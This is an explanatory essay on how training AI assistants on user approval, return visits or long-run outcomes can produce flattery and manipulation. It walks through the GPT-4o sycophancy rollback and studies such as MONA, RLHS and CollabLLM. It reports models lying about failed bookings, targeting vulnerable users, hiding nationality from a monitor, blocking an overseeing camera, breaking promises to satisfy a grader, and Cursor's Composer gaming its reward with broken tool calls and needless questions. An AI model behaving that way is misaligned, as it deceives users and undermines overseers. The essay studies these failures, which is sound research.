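An AI assistant such as ChatGPT can write a new conspiracy theory for Bob, while a feed can show him only those that somebody has already posted. The assistant can also answer his doubts about the theory and change its tone if he seems unconvinced. It may remember what he told it last month, and it may act for him, for example by booking a flight. These abilities make assistants more useful than feeds, but they also create more ways to get a good reaction from users without helping them.

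Companies collect two main kinds of reaction. Approval, a form of immediate engagement, is a judgment of a single reply, such as a thumbs-up, a heart or a choice between two answers. Return, or retention, is whether the person uses the assistant again the next day, week or month. If flattery works like clickbait, users will approve of it at first and then gradually leave, and a company that measures return will find the problem. An episode at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, suggests this may not happen quickly.

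### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy.

OpenAI trains its assistants partly with reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

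A useful signal can favor flattery if it has too much weight. In an invented example, the main signal scores an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal makes up 30% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, 0.71 to 0.69. At 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68.

Before launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision. Two days after the release, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. The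 next day it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to block future launches over problems with a model's behavior, even if A/B tests looked good.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before the longer account, attributes the mistake to focusing too much on short-term feedback and not fully considering how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The company planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. That would have prevented the mistake only if the long-term measure had disagreed with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

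### Did the flattered users come back?

At least one measure of return visits seems to have agreed with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that engineers made many candidates for the April update and tested a handful on users. Four employees said that users preferred the replies of the standout version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which judged the replies directly, objected that HH flattered people and was too eager to keep conversations going, a problem that neither approval nor return visits had revealed.

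*As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, a Wall Street Journal article reposted by Low (2025), describes a similar pattern in GPT-4o more generally. OpenAI had trained the model heavily on users' choices between pairs of replies, millions of which ChatGPT collected each day. Early versions trained this way showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning, but one person who worked on the model said the approach had produced a "wow" increase in daily active users.

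These accounts come from unnamed employees and include neither figures for return visits nor the length of the HH test. HH might have lost its advantage later, as clickbait did in Facebook's two-year comparison. Many of ChatGPT's most vocal users disliked the flattery as soon as they saw it.

Other users stayed attached to GPT-4o for much longer. The rollback restored a March version that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman also considered too sycophantic. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less effusive GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that the new model was cold, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI later scheduled GPT-4o's retirement for February 2026. By then, Fortune (2026) reports, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day, or about 100,000 people if ChatGPT had 100 million daily users.

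GPT-4o shows that an assistant can annoy some users and keep others coming back for more than a year. Average retention would combine both groups, so whether it rose or fell would depend on their sizes. The users who stayed may have done so for GPT-4o's warmth, writing or familiarity, so we can't tell from their staying how many wanted flattery.

### What the companies say about return visits

OpenAI defended return visits as a metric a few months after the rollback. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company does not aim to hold people's attention, and that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked. But OpenAI also tracks how often people come back, because it takes regular visits as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. It argues that people whom ChatGPT really helps will also want to keep subscribing.

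Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, was more skeptical in February 2026. Its *Claude is a space to think* says that the time people spend with an assistant and how often they return "aren't necessarily aligned with being genuinely helpful." The most useful conversation might be short, or might settle the matter so the user doesn't need another.

Neither company treats time spent as a measure of success, and OpenAI could accept that return visits don't always reflect usefulness. The companies disagree about how strongly a return visit suggests that the assistant was useful. It is probably good evidence when users can check the result, since a programmer whose code keeps failing will try another assistant. It is weaker evidence for personal advice, because people often ask for advice when they can't judge the answer.

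When Anthropic promised to keep advertising out of Claude, it argued that earning money from ads would give an assistant's maker a reason to maximize use. OpenAI had announced plans for ads in some versions of ChatGPT only days earlier, according to Slashdot. The dispute soon became part of the companies' marketing, as the trade publication PPC Land reports in *Anthropic drops millions on Super Bowl ad savaging OpenAI's ChatGPT ad pivot*. Anthropic's post argues from incentives and offers no measurements of how ads affect an assistant's replies.

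Subscriptions don't remove the incentive completely. A company that charges a fixed monthly price earns nothing from an extra hour of conversation, but it earns more from someone who never cancels. A user who has become dependent on an assistant is unlikely to cancel, even if the assistant isn't helping. Anthropic earns its money from subscriptions and business contracts, so it also benefits when customers stay.

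Besides tracking return visits, OpenAI set a goal to increase daily use. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer new version wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a memo with the goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, Altman asked for "better use of user signals" to improve ChatGPT, according to the Journal article reposted by Low. OpenAI told the Journal that it had adjusted its training so that user feedback would not have too much influence, and that it balances this feedback with expert review.

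A company may set a target for daily users without ever using it as a reward signal to train the model. But if staff keep the versions that help them meet the target, they still select for return visits, as companies do when they choose between versions of a feed.

### Training an assistant to get hearts

Meta trained an assistant on approval from real users and published the results. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can mark a reply with a heart, which they do for about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict the probability that a reply would get a heart, then used this prediction as a reward signal alongside separate signals for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions of the assistant that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million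 prompts in a live test.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness scores come from a model that imitates expert judges, not from the users in the live test. Safety scores also fell in both versions trained on hearts. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, and replies became more cheerful.

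The increase in goodbyes shows how a proxy can fail once a system optimizes it. Users often gave a heart as they ended a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version trained with the largest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye to people who hadn't finished, and in one conversation it did so after almost every message. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. OpenAI's testers had complained that HH did the opposite and kept conversations going. Training on approval can therefore lengthen or shorten conversations, depending on when people tend to express approval.

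Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because hearts predicted whether users would return. Among new users, a 10-percentage-point increase in the share of first-day replies that received a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of being active 8 to 14 days later. The same increase for thumbs-up ratings was associated with 5% higher odds. These are correlations, and people who already liked the assistant may have been more likely both to give hearts and to return.

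Even if hearts did cause people to return, the effect of the training would be tiny. The 28% increase raised the share of replies with hearts only from 0.1% to 0.128%, which at the estimated rate would raise the odds of return by about 0.02%. The researchers did not report whether retention changed. They suggest retention as a possible future training signal, but warn that such long-term signals can be much harder to predict from a model's replies.

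### Learning which users to mislead

Williams and Carroll's language models learned to target a vulnerable 2% of simulated users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, another language model decided which replies would get a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and training made the approved replies more likely.

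The researchers tried this in four settings, at first with users who all rewarded bad behavior:

- Users seeking therapy wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and the model learned to encourage them.
- Users asking for a booking could not see that the booking tool had failed. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage the user from traveling.
- Users unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking, asked for advice. The model learned to leave out the risks.
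- Users asking about politics revealed their own views, and the model learned to agree strongly with them, however extreme they were.

The experiment in which 2% of users were vulnerable used the therapy setting. Targeting works there because users reveal something about themselves in what they write. With paid raters, the model usually has no information about the person who will judge the reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Suppose a harmful reply gets approval from 90% of vulnerable users and 10% of the rest, while a responsible reply gets approval from 30% and 70%. If 2% of users are vulnerable, giving everyone the responsible reply earns 69.2% approval, and giving everyone the harmful one earns 11.6%. Giving each group the reply it prefers earns 70.4%, so the targeted model would look like a small improvement in an A/B test.

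The obvious safeguards were unreliable. Adding ordinary safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, improved the model's scores on standard safety tests but did little to reduce its harmful behavior in the therapy setting. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model switched from lying about the booking to subtler attempts to talk the user out of it. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model did no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so OpenAI's promised sycophancy tests could miss a model that flatters only certain people.

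This experiment measured approval within one or two exchanges, not whether users came back. Williams and Carroll also tried horizons of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harmful behavior. They attribute this to unstable training, so the result is weak evidence that longer horizons are safe. The experiment also can't show how many real people would reward harmful replies.

### Flattery and the intention to return

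Experiments with real people suggest that a preference for agreement is common. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 language models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other members had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the posters 51% of the time on average.

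The researchers then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to a sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more "in the right" than those who talked to the other version. They were also 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that participants rated the sycophantic chatbot's replies 9% higher for quality and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

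A stated intention to return is a closer measure of return than a thumbs-up, but participants gave it after only one conversation. The comparison also exaggerates how much people prefer flattery to balanced advice, because the researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable." Some participants may have liked the first chatbot because the second was harsh. The difference in how right people felt could also come partly from the critical chatbot making them doubt themselves.

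If flattery does make people less willing to apologize, a retention metric may not show the harm even when measured over a longer period. Someone who takes bad advice about a quarrel may lose a friend months later, but they may blame the friend and return to the assistant for sympathy.

### Weeks of use and dependence

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examines loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month and also analyzed survey responses from more than 4,000 users. Talking to ChatGPT by voice made no difference, though the researchers had expected it to. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had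 the worst mental and social outcomes.

The trial was randomized, but participants partly chose how much they used the chatbot. Lonely people may turn to a chatbot more often, so the link between heavy use and poor outcomes doesn't show that one caused the other. The paper cautions that high use alone can't explain the outcomes. The trial also didn't compare an assistant selected for return visits with one that wasn't, so it can't show whether such selection increases dependence. Its results are still a reason not to treat frequent use as a sign that someone is doing well.

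Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, are a clearer example of how users can return without benefiting. Earlier research cited in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* found that people who depend on Replika, one such app, often believe their companion has needs and emotions they must attend to. Retention metrics count a user who opens the app out of worry that the companion feels neglected the same as one who opens it for comfort. According to the same paper, chatbots can reduce loneliness, at least in the short term, so some of these visits may help users.

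Few users show signs of strong attachment to a general assistant. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI analyzed a sample of conversations and found "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT" in 0.15% of users, which would be about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. It found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07%. These figures don't measure how many people would have had the same problems without ChatGPT.

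Groups this small barely affect an average. Suppose a new version raised the chance of returning the next day from 50% to 90% among the 0.15% of users who were most attached, and changed nothing for anyone else. The overall return rate would rise by 0.06 percentage points, and an A/B test would need about 11 million users in each group to detect the change reliably. A company that compared only average return rates would probably miss the change, but a model trained on individual users' reactions could still learn to treat the most attached users differently. To find the problem, the company would have to examine its heaviest users separately and read what the assistant was telling them.

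## Should AI assistants be trained on long-run outcomes?

If thumbs-up ratings and daily visits can both favor a flattering assistant, developers could judge it by later outcomes instead. Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google (2026) argue for this in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* because they think training on immediate preferences overlooks gradual harms such as lost skills and weaker friendships. But they warn against copying recommender systems, because platforms that moved from clicks to "long-term value" mostly ended up measuring retention. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that companies should offer at least one optional mode trained and evaluated for users' long-term well-being.

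Other researchers would reward a model for one step at a time and rely on an overseer to consider each step's long-term effects. They worry that a system trained on long-run outcomes will achieve them in ways that nobody would have approved.

### Judging advice after its consequences

Developers usually train assistants on ratings that people give right after reading a reply. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that these raters have to guess how the advice will turn out, and that the assistant's words can distort the guess. An assistant that falsely tells a shopper that a television has 8K resolution may get a good rating because the shopper rates the reply before using the television.

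Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, delays the rating:

1. A simulated user with a fixed requirement, such as 8K resolution, asks the assistant about three products. Only the assistant can see the table of features.
2. The user buys one of the products or none.
3. A language model simulates the result, for example that the television turns out not to have 8K.
4. An evaluator compares two such interactions, including their results, and picks the better one.
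5. Training makes replies like those in the preferred interaction more likely.

The simulated result doesn't depend on what the assistant claimed, so a false claim no longer helps once the user has bought the wrong television.

Liang and colleagues give a purchase a utility of −1 if the product fails the requirement. Otherwise, the utility is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,500 when a suitable product was available for $1,000 scores 0.67. Buying nothing scores 0. In simulation, a small model trained on immediate ratings earned an average rating of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, while its users' average utility was −0.71. When the model was trained on ratings given after users saw simulated results, the average rating was 0.41 and the utility 0.18. Utility was still positive, at 0.12, when the assistant's own less accurate model simulated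 those results.

They then tested two trained assistants on 200 people, who each received a requirement and chose among products in an imaginary store.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the result (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

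The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a company that looked only at those would have had no reason to choose the more honest assistant.

Liang and colleagues also prove a bound on how much an evaluator can miss by not waiting longer. If the evaluator sees N steps of consequences, the estimated difference in utility between two policies is wrong by at most

γ^(N+1) × R/(1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor and R is the gap between the highest and lowest possible reward per step. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the largest possible error falls from 9 at N = 0 to about 3.1 at N = 10 and 0.4 at N = 30.

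The proof assumes that the user's preferences stay fixed, as the requirements did in the experiments, so it doesn't cover an assistant that persuades the shopper not to care about resolution.

### Rewarding a reply for the rest of the conversation

Immediate ratings can also discourage assistants from asking questions. Suppose somebody wants a program that splits a text file into words. One assistant assumes that common words should be left out and writes the program right away. Another first asks what the user wants. The program looks more helpful than the question, even if it turns out to be wrong.

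Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, reward a reply for its effect on the conversation that follows:

1. The model drafts several replies to the user's latest message.
2. For each reply, a second language model plays the user, who has a goal in mind, and the conversation continues for a few turns.
3. The training software scores each simulated conversation as task success − min(λ × length, 1) + interactivity. Here λ sets the penalty for making the user read and write more, and another language model rates interactivity.
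4. The average score over the simulated conversations becomes the reply's reward, and training favors replies with higher rewards.

In the programming example, this reward favored the assistant that asked first, while a judge of immediate helpfulness favored the one that guessed. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between performance and the amount of computation.

In a test with 201 people who wrote blog posts, stories or personal statements, CollabLLM raised their satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%. One participant complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything," and a CollabLLM user of having to repeat information.

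This is good evidence that training a model to look a few turns ahead helps people finish a task. But conversations averaged 28 minutes, so the study provides little evidence about effects over months. The reward also includes an engagement measure, the interactivity rating. The simulated users' goals never changed, so the model couldn't earn more reward in training by talking them into an easier goal.

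### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address a danger that grows with the number of steps. An agent with many steps can use the early ones to weaken the checks on the later ones. Their method is called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval:

1. The agent takes one step, such as writing a message or a piece of code.
2. An overseer scores the step's immediate result and adds an estimate of how useful the step will be later, without seeing what actually follows.
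3. Training adjusts the agent's behavior at that step using only this score, and ignores every later reward.

The agent can still carry out long plans, as long as each step looks sensible to the overseer. The team uses the causal diagrams of Everitt and colleagues to prove that such an agent has an incentive to influence its present reward and approval, but none to influence later states or rewards.

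They compared this method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same reward for each step.

- **Writing tests and code.** A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The first reward depended on whether the tests were correct, but not on how thoroughly they covered the problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced correct but trivial tests, which made the second reward easy to earn. The programs then did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. MONA earned less reward in training but wrote better programs.
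- **Reviewing loans.** A model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, where a monitor didn't detect it. MONA's decisions did not depend on nationality.
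- **Moving boxes.** An agent on a grid was supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would end the task. With a long horizon, it blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both into the hole. With MONA, it pushed in one box and stopped.

However, MONA can't learn a good strategy that the overseer doesn't recognize as good. In the loan task, it scored about as well as possible without using nationality, but ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher. In the box task, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well when the overseer's estimates were poor. Farquhar and colleagues intended the method for systems whose plans people can't evaluate. They didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose failures they thought developers could still detect and fix.

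*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reports reproducing the box result and running first tests of approval scores that come from a learned model instead of a programmed rule. None of the three original environments included a user whose wants could change, so they provide only indirect evidence about manipulation.

### Late judgment and multi-step training

Liang and colleagues want the evaluator to see what happened before judging, while Farquhar and colleagues want the overseer to judge without seeing it. Part of the disagreement disappears if we separate when someone judges from how many of its own steps the system learns to exploit.

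| Method | What the judge knows | Which steps the training credits |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | The reply | One reply |
| MONA | The step and a forecast of its usefulness | One step |
| Hindsight simulation | A simulated result of the user's decision | One consultation |
| CollabLLM | A simulated continuation of the conversation | A reply, for its effect on the next few turns |
| Reinforcement learning on return visits | The user's behavior weeks later | Every reply in those weeks |

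Judging late helped in the shopping experiment, but the coding and box experiments show the danger of training a system to coordinate many steps. A developer could therefore wait for a consultation's result but use it to judge only that consultation.

That combination isn't always safe, as another version of the loan experiment shows. The overseer gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let the copy make the loan decision, and used the result to score the summary. The model that wrote the summaries could no longer coordinate with its own later steps, but it still learned to convey nationality through each summary's tone, and the copy responded to it. Farquhar and colleagues cite this result in reply to Liang and colleagues. Farquhar's group prefers to have the overseer forecast consequences and to reduce flattery by other means, such as tools that help people evaluate replies.

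Judging an assistant by later outcomes is safest when the assistant can't change the facts being judged. A sales pitch can't change a television's resolution, but advice can change what a person wants or how they remember the past month. Forecasts are vulnerable too, because an assistant can mislead the person making them. If the user is also the overseer, MONA's approval score becomes much like a thumbs-up, and Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't solve flattery within a single reply.

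### A health assistant judged in three ways

Nadia's doctor advises her to exercise, and she decides to walk for half an hour five days a week. One rainy evening, she tells her AI health assistant that she is too tired to walk. It could tell her she has earned a rest, ask her to check in with it before every walk, or help her arrange to walk with a neighbor. The percentages below are invented.

| Reply | She approves of the next message | She still uses the assistant after a month | She meets her own goal after a month |
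|---|---|---|---|
| "You've earned a rest" | 85% | 60% | 20% |
| Check in before every walk | 65% | 90% | 40% |
| Walk with a neighbor | 60% | 50% | 65% |

Training an assistant on next-message approval rewards it for telling Nadia what she wants to hear. Training it on whether she returns after a month rewards it for making her feel that she can't walk without its help, and penalizes it for giving advice that means she no longer needs it.

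Whether Nadia meets her own goal is the best of these measures, but it can fail in a different way. If the company asks her after a month whether she met her goal, the assistant can improve the result by persuading her to lower it to two short walks a week. The company could prevent this by recording the goal at the start and using a step counter. But then the assistant would get a better result by urging her to walk on an injured knee, and changing the goal for a good reason would count as a failure. The company would also need to measure injuries and have someone independent approve any new goal.

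The number of conversations rewarded together also matters. Suppose the company credits every conversation in the month with the final result. Lowering Nadia's ambitions might take a week of small suggestions, none of which would work alone, but training could reinforce the whole sequence. If a nurse instead scored each conversation by how much it was likely to help with the recorded goal, the early suggestions would be rewarded only if the nurse approved of them. However, the nurse might also reject an unusual method that would have worked.

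The company could use results after a month to check whether the nurse's scores predict success. But if it also kept whichever version of the assistant had the best results after a month, that selection would again optimize the assistant over a long horizon, as it does for feeds.

Results after a month are also a weak signal about any single conversation, because so much else affects Nadia in the meantime. Anderson and colleagues describe signals that are easier to collect. Experts could score each reply for behavior that psychologists associate with well-being, such as keeping sympathy separate from agreement. A model could also predict a conversation's eventual outcome from its first part. Both are proxies, and somebody would have to check them against real outcomes.

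Follow-up questions about people's lives threaten their privacy, and an assistant that pursues someone's long-term good can become paternalistic. Anderson and colleagues would therefore make the mode optional and let users choose whether the assistant carries out requests, thinks a problem through with them or challenges them. Users could also overrule the assistant. These protections are sensible, but the people who depend most on reassurance may be the least likely to choose to be challenged.

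### Learning to please the grader

A nurse's score, a survey and a step counter can all become targets. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether training makes models prioritize what their grader rewards over what users or developers want. The grader here is the automated process that scores a model's answers.

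Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other learned the reverse. If a model tries to satisfy its grader, the two copies should behave differently.

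In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool it needed for the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports how often each copy of the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The researchers also used harmless differences in coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users and developers during training. Their behavior changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The trend was strong in some evaluations and weak or uncertain in others.

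Højmark and colleagues didn't vary the optimization horizon, so their study doesn't show that longer horizons cause this behavior. It covered coding and related tasks, and the models lacked the safety training of a released product. But it suggests that a better outcome measure may not be enough. A health assistant that learned to pursue its score could help Nadia while the score tracked her goal, then mislead her when it found an easier way to score well. MONA would remove the reward for preparing such a trick over many steps, but the assistant could still try to impress the nurse in each conversation.

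### Long tasks and long-run influence

Training for long tasks is different from training for long-run influence, although people call both "long-horizon". A coding agent may take hundreds of steps to repair a program without changing what anybody wants, while a single reply to a grieving person may affect them for months.

Much of the recent work concerns tasks. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) finds that the gains come mainly from carrying out long sequences and recovering from errors, and less from choosing better individual steps. Achieving these gains doesn't require rewarding an assistant for changing a user. The test-writing experiment shows that long tasks have their own dangers, but developers can often check a program in ways they can't check a person's values.

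Other projects train models on interactions with real or simulated users. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) looks for ways to learn directly from ordinary conversations, without separate ratings. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) treats the user's next message as a training signal, since it may approve, reject or correct what the agent did. This helps only when the reactions are informative. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) fits simulated users to real people's histories, and reports that they prepare a model for varied users better than simulated users with one fixed description. More realistic simulations should make assistants more useful, but they could also make a model better at influencing people if the reward favored doing so.

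*Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) estimates a separate reward for each turn in tutoring, writing and medical recommendation, partly because people's reactions vary so much that models have trouble learning to predict long-run value. This is a practical argument for judging shorter steps, apart from any concern about manipulation.

Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, already trains its Composer model on real users' reactions. In an A/B test, users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Cursor says reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its developers didn't intend, is especially acute in this kind of training. According to a summary by daily.dev, Composer learned to avoid bad scores by making broken requests to its software tools, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions.

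Wu and colleagues trained their model to ask questions because questions helped people get what they wanted, while Composer asked unnecessary questions, which protected its score. A developer could credit a coding agent for the effects of its edits over hundreds of steps and have an overseer judge each message to the user separately. Questions are hard to assign to either part of this scheme because they are part of the task and also affect how the user reacts. The overseer would have to judge whether the agent needed the answer.
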